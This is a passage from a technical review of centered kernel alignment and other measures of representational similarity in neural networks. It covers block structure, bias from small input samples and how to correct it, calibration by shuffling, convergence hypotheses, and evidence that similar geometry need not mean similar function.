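Kornblith and colleagues took a 10-layer convolutional network without skip connections and made deeper versions by repeating its layers two, four and eight times. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 93.9% with 10 layers to 94.8% with 18, then fell to 93.7% with 34 and 91.3% with 66. In the similarity map of the 66-layer network, more than half of the layers, including distant ones, were very similar to the last.

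On its own, this pattern could mean that the later layers had stopped doing anything useful, or that their changes had too little variance to show up in CKA. To find out, Kornblith and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier on each layer's activations. In the shallower networks, the classifier's accuracy kept improving with depth. In the 66-layer network, it levelled off less than halfway through, in agreement with the map. The classifier used the class labels and CKA did not, so the classifier's accuracy is a separate check on the map.

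Networks with skip connections showed no such plateau. The regular grid in the 62-layer network's map, described earlier, gives this view modest support, because the map showed where the skip connections were even though the calculation uses no information about their position.

### Large squares in the maps of large networks

The most detailed study of a pattern in similarity maps began with *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020). The researchers trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The deep networks had 32 to 164 layers, while the wide ones had 14 to 38 layers and up to ten times the usual number of channels. The researchers trained ten copies of each design from different starting weights and computed debiased CKA between all pairs of layers, using batches of 256 test images and ten passes through the test set.

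The maps of small networks showed the familiar grid. As the networks grew deeper or wider, a large bright square appeared, usually in the last two thirds of the network, where many consecutive layers had very similar representations. Nguyen and colleagues call this "block structure", but this report uses "square" because "block" also means a small group of layers. Wide networks had squares even after their skip connections were removed, so shared skip paths cannot be the whole explanation.

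Whether a square appeared depended on the size of a network relative to its training data. Networks too small to have a square when trained on all of CIFAR-10 developed one when trained on a fraction of the images. With CIFAR-100, deep networks needed more layers before a square appeared, so the researchers added networks of 218 and 224 layers. Once a square is visible, adding layers often brings little or no gain in accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the 164-layer networks reached 94.4%, against 94.3% for those with 110 layers.

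Nguyen and colleagues used the eigenvector formula for linear CKA to explain the high scores. In layers inside a square, the first principal component accounted for most of the variance. As that share approaches 1 in two layers, the other terms in the formula vanish and CKA approaches (u₁·v₁)², the squared dot product of their first components. The layers in a square had nearly the same first component, and removing it from the activations made most of the square disappear. In networks without a square, removing the first component barely changed the map.

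They then tested whether the layers in a square were redundant. Linear classifiers trained on each layer improved steadily with depth in networks without a square, but improved little across the layers inside a square. Next, they deleted residual blocks one at a time from the end of each stage (a run of layers with feature maps of the same size), leaving the skip connections in place so the signal could still pass through. Deleting blocks from the middle stage had little effect on accuracy in networks with a square, but lowered it in networks without one.

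Every copy of a large network had a square in its similarity map, but the layers inside one copy's square were very different from those inside any other's. Layers outside the squares still matched to some extent across copies. Nguyen and colleagues could not tell from this whether the squares reflected something real about the data or an accident of training.

### The images behind the squares

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, found that a few test images produced the leading pattern. Most images had small values along the first principal component, but these few had values orders of magnitude larger than the median. They also looked alike. In one 164-layer network they all had blue backgrounds, and in another network of the same design they had white ones. In networks trained on Patch Camelyon, a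 set of tissue scans, the images with large values had features such as clear pink backgrounds or large dark spots.

The researchers removed the 10% of test images with the largest values and recomputed the maps. The square disappeared in all three 164-layer networks they examined. In one of them, removing 1% of the images was enough.

A few inputs can produce a high CKA score between two sites that otherwise have nothing in common. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, and each site has fifty uncorrelated features of variance 1, none of them correlated with the other site's features. Suppose both sites also have one shared feature that equals 50 for ten of the inputs and 0 for the other 990. Its variance is 24.75. In the CKA formula, the shared feature contributes 24.75², or about 613, to both the numerator and the denominator, and the other fifty features add 50 to the denominator, so CKA is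 613/663 = 0.92. Without the ten inputs CKA would be 0, apart from chance overlap, so the score of 0.92 reflects how the two sites treat only 1% of the inputs.

To confirm that background colour was responsible, Nguyen and colleagues filled a whole image with the colour of a dominant image's top-left pixel. In the network that favoured blue backgrounds, a solid blue image produced larger activations than the original photograph, while a solid white image produced much smaller ones. The network that favoured white showed the reverse. Randomly altering the colours of the training images made the squares fainter.

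The choice of kernel affected how clear the squares were. Linear CKA gave particularly strong squares. A cosine kernel, which ignores the size of the activations, and RBF kernels with various bandwidths gave different maps of the same large networks. Without the dominant images, no kernel produced a large square.

They also followed a 110-layer network through 300 passes over the training data. The leading pattern accounted for most of the variance after only about 30 training steps, and the map hardly changed after the 20th pass. But the dominant images kept changing long after that, and in the first half of training the layers in the square were quite different from those in the finished network. Two maps can therefore look the same even when the representations behind them differ.

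Finally, they trained networks with a penalty that applied whenever the first component of a layer exceeded 20% of the variance. This removed the squares without reducing accuracy:

| Network and training data | Standard training (%) | With the penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 164 layers, CIFAR-10 | 94.4 | 94.5 |
| 224 layers, CIFAR-100 | 74.0 | 75.2 |
| 56 layers, 6% of CIFAR-10 | 77.8 | 79.2 |

A large network evidently doesn't need a square to perform well. The penalty also made separately trained networks more alike. Nguyen and colleagues warn against attributing the gains in accuracy to the missing squares, since a change in training can affect accuracy in other ways.

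These two studies are probably the best argument for reading similarity maps, because an unexpected pattern led to a discovery about how large networks respond to simple features of images. They also show how easily a map can be misread. A small group of dominant images produced the high CKA scores, so the obvious reading of a bright square, that its layers represent test images in general in similar ways, was wrong. The deletion experiment showed that the layers were redundant, because it measured accuracy on test images without singling out the dominant ones, but the CKA scores could not have established this. The work also covers only large networks trained on fairly small image collections, and Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether models trained on much larger and more varied data, such as language models, behave the same way.

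### Recovering families of models and regions of the brain

More recent work has applied the logic of the layer-matching test to a wider range of systems. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, compared 35 vision models trained on the same ImageNet photographs. They grouped the models into families by architecture and by whether training had used class labels. They argued that a good measure should give higher scores to pairs within a family than to pairs from different families. They expressed this difference as d′, the gap between the two average scores divided by the typical standard deviation of the two sets of scores.

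| Measure | d′ between model families |
|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 |
| Linear prediction | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | 1.02 |

Soft matching pairs individual units across two models, which can have different numbers of units. Model families became harder to tell apart as the mapping between models became more flexible, from soft matching through Procrustes to linear prediction. Wu and colleagues suggest that information a linear readout can recover may be common to many kinds of model, while the arrangement of inputs is more specific to a family. They leave open the possibility that the weak results come from the measures themselves. The nearly equal results for RSA and linear CKA count as one finding, because the two measures coincide under suitable centering.

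The comparison covers whole models, so it supports the choice of CKA more than it supports any reading of a map within one network. The second half of the study comes closer to supporting such a reading. Wu and colleagues compared regions of the visual system across four people, using brain scans from when each had looked at the same 1,000 photographs. Here too, measures based on geometry separated the regions better than measures based on flexible mappings. The regions also have an accepted order, from the first visual area, V1, through V2, V3 and V4 to higher areas. Of the single measures, RSA and linear CKA followed this order most closely, with similarity falling as regions lay further apart in that order. Readers of similarity maps rely on this pattern when they take a gradual fade away from the diagonal as a sign of gradual processing.

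Combining the measures improved the separation a great deal. Wu and colleagues built a network of similarities from each measure and repeatedly strengthened the links that several measures supported. The combined score reached a d′ of 12.42 for the models and 21.45 for the brain regions. Some of this gain follows from the method, which is designed to tighten groups of close neighbours. But a plain average of the measures did not produce the same gain, so the measures seem to carry partly different information. The combined map also grouped models trained without labels together, whether they were convolutional networks or transformers, a grouping the researchers had not built into their families.

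### Predicting similarity from the weights

If similarity between sites reflects how networks are organised, it should be predictable from the networks themselves. Lin, Herbst and Jegelka (2026), in *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs*, trained a neural network called PARIS to do this. Its input is a graph of every operation and weight that leads up to a given site. The graph omits later layers because they cannot affect the activations there. By design, reordering a layer's units changes only the labels of the graph's nodes.

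Lin and colleagues measured the similarity between many pairs of sites in a collection of trained models, using CKA and several other measures. They trained PARIS to reproduce these scores, then tested it on models it had not encountered, giving it only their architecture and weights and no activations. The models were residual networks and vision transformers of various widths and depths, trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

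One predicted CKA map compared 27 sites in a 56-layer residual network with 9 sites in a 20-layer one. The strongest matches formed a band from early sites in both networks to late sites in both, with several consecutive sites in the deeper network matched to the same or neighbouring sites in the shallower one. This fits the earlier finding that extra layers slot in between existing ones. Depth alone could produce such a band, so the comparison with simpler predictors matters. One of these used only basic facts about the architecture, such as a site's depth and the number of weights before it. The version of PARIS that examines two sites together ranked pairs more accurately than this predictor and the other simple ones tested, which indicates that the trained weights contain information about similarity that depth does not.

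The most useful result concerns stitching, which joins the early layers of one model to the late layers of another through a small trained adapter. For each late part, Lin and colleagues let each selection method pick five of 20 possible connections to try. The connections that PARIS picked lost less accuracy than those of any other method limited to five, although its training had included no stitching results. Similarity scores thus helped to predict whether parts of different networks would work together. However, the version of PARIS that predicted similarity better, which examines sites jointly, chose worse connections on CIFAR-10 than the version that encodes each site separately.

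Once PARIS has been trained and the models encoded, a comparison takes about 1/37 of the time and about 1/11 of the peak memory of a direct measurement. The method needs a collection of trained models to learn from, and the main results are for small image networks. It also has the same weaknesses as the scores it learns to reproduce, so if a few images dominate the measured CKA between two sites, an accurate prediction will reflect those images too.

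### How much its proponents claim

The researchers cited here are fairly cautious about what a score means. Kornblith and colleagues call measuring similarity between representations an "ill-defined problem", because it is unclear which aspects of a representation a measure should capture. They claim that CKA finds corresponding layers much better than earlier methods, but leave open whether other kernels or weightings of the components would be better still. Wu and colleagues hold that no single measure gives a complete account and that each should be judged by the kind of structure it can recover. Lin and colleagues use predicted scores to decide which connections to test, and then test them.

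None of these researchers claims that a high score shows that two layers do the same job. Nguyen and colleagues found that the layers inside a square still apply nonlinear transformations to their inputs, with about as many active units as layers elsewhere. They also found that networks without squares had similar representations at the same relative depth, even when one network was wide and the other deep. Yet wide and deep networks made different mistakes. On CIFAR-10, 100 networks with 62 layers and 100 with 14 layers of double width had almost identical average accuracy, at about 94.1%, but the two groups differed on individual images by much more than two groups of the same design did.

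## The case for correcting scores before reading them

A CKA score is an estimate from a limited set of inputs. With few inputs and many units, it can exceed 0.9 for two sites that have nothing in common. Researchers who favor correcting scores before reading them argue that many disputed scores are errors of this kind, or come from comparing scores with different baselines. They have found ways to measure these errors and remove most of them.

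### Why unrelated sites can score 0.95

Suppose we fill two activation matrices with independent random numbers from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each matrix has n = 200 rows, one per input, and d = 4,096 columns, the width of many language models. The two matrices are unrelated, so their similarity should be close to 0.

In each Gram matrix, a diagonal entry is the dot product of an input with itself. This is a sum of d squares, so it is close to d, or 4,096. An off-diagonal entry is the dot product of two unrelated inputs. Its positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so its size is typically about √d, or 64. Both Gram matrices are therefore close to the same multiple of the identity matrix, which makes the score high whatever the sites represent. An RBF kernel with a very small bandwidth produces high scores for the same reason.

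The size of the effect follows from a short derivation. In the numerator of CKA, the products of the diagonal entries add up to about nd², while the off-diagonal products average out to zero because the sites are unrelated. In the denominator, each matrix meets itself, so the off-diagonal entries no longer cancel. They add about n(n − 1)d to the nd² from the diagonal. This gives nd² / (nd² + n(n − 1)d), or d/(n − 1 + d). Including the centering step changes it slightly:

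CKA ≈ d / (n + d)

The formula is approximate because it divides the average numerator by the average denominator. With d = 4,096, it gives 0.95 for n = 200 and 0.29 for n = 10,000. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated unrelated Gaussian data with 200 inputs and 8,192 units and obtained a CKA of 0.976, the same value the formula gives.

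Sites that really are related have inflated scores too. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, analyse two sites that share a random signal and each add noise of their own. They prove that for a fixed number of inputs, CKA approaches 1 as the sites get wider, however weak the shared signal is. If c is the CKA that unlimited inputs would give, the same calculation as above puts the expected score at about (d + nc)/(d + n). With 4,096 units, this gives:

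| Inputs | Unrelated sites | Sites with a true CKA of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 10,000 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| 100,000 | 0.04 | 0.28 |

With 200 inputs, the two cases are almost impossible to tell apart.

These figures assume that activations vary equally in every direction, which is rare in trained networks. For unequal variances λ₁, λ₂, …, the derivation goes through with d replaced by an effective dimension,

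D = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

D equals d when all the variances are equal, and 1 when a single direction has all the variance. A site with one direction of variance 100 and fifty of variance 1, as in an earlier example, has a D of only 2.2. Two unrelated sites of this kind would score about 0.01 on 200 inputs. The width of a layer therefore sets an upper limit on the inflation, which can be far smaller.

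Inflation can also create patterns in a similarity map. On 1,000 inputs, two unrelated sites with 512 equally varying units each would score 0.34, compared with 0.80 for two sites with 4,096 each. If layers differ in width or effective dimension, some regions of the map will be brighter for that reason alone.

### Removing each input's comparison with itself

The inflation comes from the diagonal of the Gram matrices, so the standard correction removes it. Let K̃ and L̃ be the two Gram matrices with their diagonal entries set to zero, and let 1 be a column of n ones. The unbiased estimate of HSIC is

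HSIC_u = [ tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 · 1ᵀK̃L̃1 / (n − 2) ] / (n(n − 3))

The first term adds up the products of matching entries over all pairs of different inputs. The other two terms do the centering, using the sums of the entries and of the rows. The formula needs at least four inputs. Debiased CKA uses this estimate for all three HSIC terms in the CKA formula, and its values can be negative.

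The two units from the earlier four-input example, a = (1, 1, −1, −1) and b = (1, −1, 1, −1), have an ordinary CKA of 0. But there are only three ways to split four inputs into two pairs, so randomly shuffling the values of b gives a or −a one time in three, and the score is then 1. The average over all shuffles is 1/3, even though shuffling destroys any real relationship. Debiased CKA is 1 when the two splits coincide and −0.5 when they don't, which averages to 0. A negative score therefore means that two sites agree less than expected by chance.

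Song and colleagues derived the unbiased estimate in 2007, and Kornblith and colleagues added it to CKA in an updated version of their 2019 paper, but researchers kept publishing results that used uncorrected CKA. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) made the practical case for the correction, and later work on networks often cites it.

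### The shuffled-input control

Murphy and colleagues compared two image networks with recordings of people's brains. The functional MRI recordings, which measure blood flow, covered 720 images, and the magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings, which measure magnetic fields, covered 1,854. Such data often have more measurement points (columns) than images (rows). In the primary visual area, for example, the MRI scans had about 1,000 measurement points per person for the 720 images.

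The researchers ran each comparison with the real data, with random numbers in place of the brain data, and with the rows of the brain data shuffled. Shuffling keeps everything about the brain data except which image each row belongs to. Any similarity that remains after shuffling cannot come from the two systems responding alike to the same images.

Uncorrected CKA was high between both networks and the random numbers. With the MRI data, it was only slightly higher when the rows were in the correct order than when they were shuffled, and with the MEG data it was no different. CKA also rose with depth in both networks, even with shuffled rows. Someone who looked only at the real data could easily have taken this trend for a finding about vision.

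Debiased CKA was close to zero for the random and shuffled data. It was small but positive for the MRI data in the correct order, and it reproduced an earlier finding that early visual areas best match early layers and later areas match later ones. It showed no similarity with the MEG data. Murphy and colleagues suggest that cleaner recordings or different processing might reveal some similarity, so a corrected score of zero may only mean that the data were too noisy.

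The same problem affects language models. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) prompted the language model Qwen3-14B to imagine the scenes described in 1,024 image captions. They averaged its final-layer activations over the 128 tokens it generated for each caption and compared the result with an image model's representations of the pictures. Debiased CKA was 0.41, against 0.18 when they averaged over the prompt tokens instead.

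Averaging reduces noise, which might raise a score by itself. To check this, they added random noise to the averaged activations and shuffled the pairing of captions and images. Under debiased CKA, adding noise lowered the score when the pairing was correct, but the noise-free average had no advantage when the pairs were shuffled. Under uncorrected CKA, adding noise or shuffling the pairs raised the score.

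Noise spreads the variance over more directions. By the formula for effective dimension, this raises D, and with it the score that unrelated sites would get. The earlier result that noise can drastically lower CKA came from two otherwise identical sites, which had a lot of real agreement for the noise to reduce.

### Calibrating against many shuffles

Gröger and colleagues turned the shuffled-input control into a correction that works with any similarity measure. They shuffle the rows of one activation matrix many times, 200 in their simulations, and compute the score each time. They then rank these scores together with the real one and take the value 95% of the way up the list as a threshold, τ. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

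s_cal = (s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or 0 if the real score s is below τ. Unrelated sites get a positive score at most 5% of the time.

In the table's case with 200 inputs and a true CKA of 0.25, the expected score is 0.965 and the shuffles average about 0.953. Using that average as τ gives a calibrated score of 0.25, the true value. The actual τ is a little higher, so the calibrated score is slightly lower.

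For CKA, the shuffling method's results closely match those of the existing formula for removing bias, and the method also covers measures that have no known formula. The correction matters less for nearest-neighbour measures. Gröger and colleagues prove that two unrelated sites share, on average, a fraction k/(n − 1) of their k nearest neighbours, whatever their width. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.01.

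Their method also deals with errors that arise from searching a map of similarity scores. Researchers often summarise the similarity of two models by the highest score between any layer of one and any layer of the other. A map of 32 layers against 24 has 768 cells, and if the models were unrelated, about 38 of those cells would pass a 5% test by chance. The highest score also tends to rise with the number of layers. In simulations with random activations, the maximum CKA was higher for models with 128 layers than for models with two.

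Comparing the real map's maximum with the distribution of maxima from shuffled maps solved the problem. Each shuffled map came from applying the same shuffle to all the layers of one model and recomputing the whole map. Calibrating every cell separately and then taking the maximum did not work. The same reasoning applies when someone reports the highest-scoring cell in a row of a similarity map as a layer's best match.

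### The claim that models converge

The most prominent claim to come under this scrutiny is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as neural networks grow and improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from text and others from images. Part of the evidence was that more capable language models have representations more similar to those of vision models.

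Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis on 1,024 image-text pairs, using 204 pairs of models from three families of language models and five families of vision models. Like the original study, they reported the highest score across layers. The ratio of units to inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8, so the larger models' scores could be inflated far more. The larger models also had more layers to search, which could inflate the highest score further.

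Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the ranking of the language models by performance from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes similarity, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. But for two nearest-neighbour measures it barely changed, staying near 0.85 for the fraction of shared neighbours and near 0.87 for CKNNA. Comparing language models with video models gave similar results.

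The models' representations seem to match in which inputs are neighbours but not in how far apart those neighbours are. RBF CKA with a small bandwidth, which depends on the actual distances between close neighbours, showed no alignment after calibration. Gröger and colleagues propose the weaker claim that capable models converge on shared local neighbourhoods, which they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They describe it as a refinement of the original hypothesis, since two models with the same overall geometry must also have the same neighbourhoods.

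The study is good evidence that the trend in CKA was mostly an artefact of model size. It is weaker evidence that overall geometry does not converge, since a correlation of 0.45 is still positive and every image-text comparison used the same 1,024 pairs. Because inflation shrinks as the number of inputs grows, repeating the comparison with tens of thousands of pairs would be a direct test.

### Why some bias remains

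Debiased CKA combines three unbiased HSIC estimates in a ratio, which generally makes the score itself biased. *Centered Kernel Distance* proves that no formula can remove this bias completely when the recorded units are a sample from a larger population. This is usually the case in neuroscience, where researchers record from a small fraction of the neurons in a brain region.

The proof uses a simple family of cases. All the units at one site follow the same pattern over the inputs. At the other site, each unit follows that pattern with probability p, and otherwise follows a second, uncorrelated pattern. The true CKA is then

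p / √(2p² − 2p + 1)

For p = 0.5 this is 0.71, the score from the earlier comparison of [a] with [a, b]. The only information about p in a sample of N units is how many of them follow the shared pattern, so the average value of any estimate is a polynomial in p of degree at most N. The true CKA is not a polynomial in p, so no estimate can be right on average for every p in a range.

The squared distance studied in the paper adds and subtracts HSIC terms without dividing them, and it has an unbiased estimate. This estimate leaves out each input's product with itself and each unit's product with itself. Its error shrinks as the numbers of inputs and units grow, at a rate that does not depend on how complex the inputs are. If there are too few units, adding inputs eventually stops reducing the error, so the paper recommends sampling roughly equal numbers of inputs and units.

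The advantage of the distance is that researchers can work out how large its error is likely to be. However, it depends on the overall scale of the activations, and the paper does not recommend it as a generally better measure.

The paper also shows that the size and direction of the bias depend on what a researcher wants to estimate. In the earlier example of two sites with independent Gaussian units, a researcher might treat the d recorded units as a sample from an infinite population. With infinitely many units, every input would be equally far from every other at both sites, so the two geometries would be identical and the true CKA would be 1. The ordinary estimate is still about d/(n + d), which is now too low. In an artificial network, researchers can usually record every unit in a layer, so the inputs are the only sample. The target is then 0, and debiased CKA corrects in the right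 direction.

### When the inputs span many categories

Even with enough inputs, which ones are used can largely determine a score. *Dogs aren't Cars*, a winning entry in a 2026 challenge on representational alignment, argues that CKA mixes agreement about categories with agreement about individual inputs. If the inputs include dogs, cars and many other categories, any two competent classifiers will separate them, and this separation can account for most of the score.

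Suppose the inputs fall into ten categories of equal size. Both sites separate the categories along the same nine directions, each with variance 5. Each site also has fifty directions of variance 1 that distinguish inputs within a category, and these are unrelated between the sites. CKA over all the inputs is 225/275, or 0.82, but the true CKA over inputs from only one category would be 0.

In the challenge entry, the vision models that aligned most closely under CKA had the lowest capacity. The entry's explanation is that small models lack the room to develop distinctive representations, so they share little beyond the categories. Restricting the inputs to dog breeds removed the broad categories and exposed disagreements between architectures. This comparison is more direct evidence that similarity depends on the inputs than that low capacity explains the alignment.

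The within-class check by Kornblith and colleagues showed that category agreement doesn't always account for a high score. But they compared networks of the same design, which are more likely to agree on details than networks of different designs.

Debiasing doesn't fix this problem, because the agreement about categories is real. The usual shuffled-input control doesn't detect it either, since shuffling all the inputs also destroys the match between categories. Shuffling only within categories is a more useful control. In the example with ten categories, this would leave the score at 0.82, showing that none of it came from agreement about individual inputs. Gröger and colleagues recommend such restricted shuffles for a related reason: their guarantee requires interchangeable inputs, and inputs that come in groups are not interchangeable.

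### What correction cannot repair

A corrected score can still be high for reasons unrelated to the researcher's question. For instance, Nguyen and colleagues traced the bright squares in maps made with debiased CKA to a few dominant images.

Tang and colleagues found a similar limit in model fingerprinting, which tries to establish whether one language model derives from another. A method called REEF compares two models' activations on 200 inputs and treats a CKA below 0.5 as a sign that they are unrelated. Debiasing lowered the score for random data from 0.976 to 0.001. But when Tang and colleagues compared seven pretrained models on 200 questions, every pair had a debiased CKA between 0.61 and 0.80, above REEF's cutoff, although none of the models derived from another.

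They also tested the base version of each model together with the version trained to follow instructions. Only the pairs from the same family are related.

| Pairs of models | Uncorrected CKA, average | Debiased CKA, average |
|---|---|---|
| Related | 0.843 | 0.801 |
| Unrelated | 0.718 | 0.646 |

The correction was much smaller here than for random data. Both drops are about what the inflation formula predicts for an effective dimension of 50, which is far below the width of these models. After debiasing, the scores of related and unrelated pairs still overlapped. The base version of Qwen3-1.7b scored 0.685 with an unrelated model, Qwen2.5-7b, and 0.674 with its own instruction-trained version.

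Tang and colleagues attribute most of the remaining similarity to training, because the same seven architectures with random weights had an average debiased CKA of 0.46. That average is still well above zero, so even untrained models can score far higher than they would with shuffled inputs.

This difficulty is greater when comparing layers of the same network. A shuffled-input control tests whether two layers are related at all, and in a transformer they almost certainly are, because the later state of the residual stream is the earlier state plus some updates. Correction can remove the part of the score that comes from having too few inputs. To find out how much of the rest is due to training, a researcher needs another baseline, such as the same network with random weights.

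## The case that similar geometry does not establish similar function

Even an unbiased CKA score with a sensible baseline describes only how two sites arrange the inputs. What the network does with that arrangement depends on the weights that follow, which CKA does not use. Two sites can therefore score high but serve different functions, or score low but serve the same one, so some researchers argue that the score is weak evidence about function.

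### One function, many geometries

The four-input example from earlier can show both failures. Suppose a hidden layer has two units, a and b, and the output is their sum. If one network multiplies a by 10 and divides its outgoing weight by 10, the output stays the same. A second network can do this to b instead. The two networks give the same output on every input, but CKA between their hidden layers, [10a, b] and [a, 10b], is only 0.02. Suppose instead that two networks have the same hidden layer, [a, b], but one outputs a and the other outputs b. CKA between the hidden layers is 1, but the outputs are uncorrelated.

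Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyzed how much the hidden layer of a two-layer linear network, W₂W₁x, can vary without changing the output. As in the argument by Raghu and co-workers, W₂ can undo any invertible linear map of the hidden layer, but the map generally changes the layer's Gram matrix unless it is a rotation or reflection. The hidden layer can also carry parts of the input that are irrelevant to the task, provided that W₂ cancels them. Almost any hidden geometry is therefore compatible with perfect performance. They demonstrated this with weights that solve a task about a hierarchy of items while the items' hidden representations trace the shape of an elephant.

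For two kinds of solution, the training data alone determine the hidden Gram matrix. The first kind solves the task with the smallest possible ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖². The second minimises ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² instead, where X holds the training inputs, so it favours small hidden activations over small first-layer weights. The two kinds generally have different Gram matrices, so two networks, one of each kind, can compute the same function and still have a similarity score below 1.

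Braun and colleagues found that, among these solutions, the networks most robust to random noise in their weights have a unique hidden geometry, because the noise adds an expected error that grows with ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖². Good performance on new data and robustness to input noise do not favour any one solution, because both depend only on the product W₂W₁. Training methods that favour small weights could lead to similar geometries, which may help to explain why CKA matches layers so well across separately trained networks. The match would then reflect the training method as well as the function.

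A nonlinear network's hidden activations can also change while its predictions stay the same. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They then changed its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, while requiring the predicted class of every training image to stay the same. Their comparisons used RSA and linear regression, but the conclusion also applies to linear CKA, which also depends on the Gram matrix.

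### Moving some of the inputs

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied a simple change that can lower CKA without affecting function. They compared a site with a copy of itself in which some of the inputs had moved together. Let X be the centred activations, and let S be a group containing a fraction ρ of the inputs. The inputs in S stay where they are, and all the others move a distance c in the same direction. As c grows, linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

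ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖mean of S‖² / (mean of ‖x‖²) × √D

where the last mean is over all the inputs x, and D is the effective dimension defined earlier.

The formula follows because CKA gives more weight to directions with larger variance. When c is large, nearly all the copy's variance lies along one pattern, which separates the inputs that moved from those that did not. CKA then depends on how much of the original site's variance lies along that pattern.

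The first term compares the sizes of the two groups. It is 1 if half the inputs moved and close to 0 if nearly all of them did. The second term measures how far the average of S originally lay from the overall average, relative to the typical squared distance of a single input. If the two groups had the same average before the move, this term is 0 and CKA falls to 0. The third term comes from the normalisation and raises the score when the variance is spread over more directions, because the Gram matrix then has a smaller norm for the same total variance. The direction of the move does not appear in the formula.

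In a test with artificial data, Davari and colleagues drew 10,000 points from a cube of side 1 in 1,000 dimensions and another 10,000 from a second cube whose centre was 1.1 units away. They moved the second cube in a random direction. Every point kept its position relative to the others in its own cube, but linear CKA soon fell below 0.2. The formula gives a limit of about 0.11 for this arrangement. RBF CKA fell similarly with the bandwidth set to the median distance. It did not change with the bandwidth set to a fifth of the median, but Davari and colleagues regard that setting as less informative because it captures only very local relationships.

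Moving one group of activations relative to another does not affect a later layer's output if the layer's weights are orthogonal to the direction of the move. When a flat boundary separates the two groups, some direction of movement always preserves both the boundary and the empty margin around it. Davari and colleagues tested this on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They fitted linear boundaries to the activations of 10,000 images just before the output, then moved the activations of one class without crossing any boundary. Linear CKA between the original and moved activations dropped to nearly 0, although the same linear classifier was more than 90% accurate on both.

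The theorem also applies when only one input moves away from the rest. After centering, this is equivalent to moving all the others in the opposite direction, so ρ is 1/n. With 10,000 inputs, an effective dimension of 50 and an outlier that started at a typical distance from the average, the limit is 0.0007. So two sites can score almost 0 even though they match exactly on 9,999 inputs.

However, the outlier has to move a long way. Suppose the original site has 50 directions of equal variance, and the outlier moves along a direction in which the other inputs do not vary. To bring CKA down to 0.71, it must move about 38 times the typical distance of an input from the average. Davari and colleagues also needed a long move in their trained network. Such extremes do occur. Nguyen and colleagues traced the bright squares in similarity maps to a few dominant images. The layers they compared shared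 these extreme inputs, which raised the score, whereas an outlier at only one of two sites lowers it.

### Changing the map and keeping the accuracy

Davari and colleagues next deliberately altered a whole similarity map. They took a network that classified CIFAR-10 images with 85.9% accuracy and trained it further to match a similarity map they had chosen while keeping its outputs close to those of the original network. During training, they gave more weight to preserving the outputs whenever accuracy on a separate set of images fell too far.

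| Target for the map | Accuracy, linear CKA (%) | Accuracy, RBF CKA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9 | 85.9 |
| First and last layers similar | 85.4 | 85.5 |
| All layers similar | 85.5 | 85.4 |
| All layers dissimilar | 85.4 | 84.3 |

Davari and colleagues made linear CKA between a network's first and last layers high, and accuracy fell by half a percentage point. They also used pictures of a Christmas tree and a carrot as target CKA maps. The resulting networks had maps that recognisably resembled the pictures, and their accuracy was 85.3% to 85.7%. When the researchers gave wide 34-layer residual networks the CKA map of a narrow one, the structures associated with width disappeared. Accuracy went from 93.9% to 93.3% at double width, from 93.7% to 94.1% at four times the width, and from 93.7% to 93.2% at five times.

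The last hidden layer of the network whose layers had all become similar was plotted to see how training had changed the map. Some images from one class had moved far away from everything else. The training goals had not required this, but it is the kind of move that the theorem describes.

The experiment shows that networks can have very different maps and still be accurate, even when the map shows the first and last layers as alike. Retraining changed the weights, so each altered map may still accurately describe the geometry of a new network. Similar accuracy also does not establish that the networks make the same mistakes, although the first training goal encouraged them to.

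Davari and colleagues say they do not intend to cast doubt on linear CKA or on recent work that used it, because some of the changes they studied may not arise in many applications. They advise particular caution when the training procedure is unknown or uncontrolled, as it can be with pretrained models downloaded from the internet. They also recommend using several similarity measures and interpreting each according to the kind of similarity it captures.

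### High scores between sites that do different work

Networks can also have a high CKA score when they have learned different things. Davari and colleagues compared three networks of the same design: one trained normally on CIFAR-10, one trained to memorise random labels for the images, and one with untrained random weights. In the early layers, the normally trained network had fairly high CKA scores with both others. But the filters in those layers looked very different, and linear classifiers trained on the layers' activations showed that the activations were not equally useful.

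The high scores probably reflect how close these layers are to the input. Even random filters preserve much of the arrangement of the original images, so early layers can resemble each other without having learned the same features. Kornblith and colleagues found that trained networks resemble each other more than they resemble untrained ones, but similarity to an untrained network can be lower overall and still be high in the first few layers.

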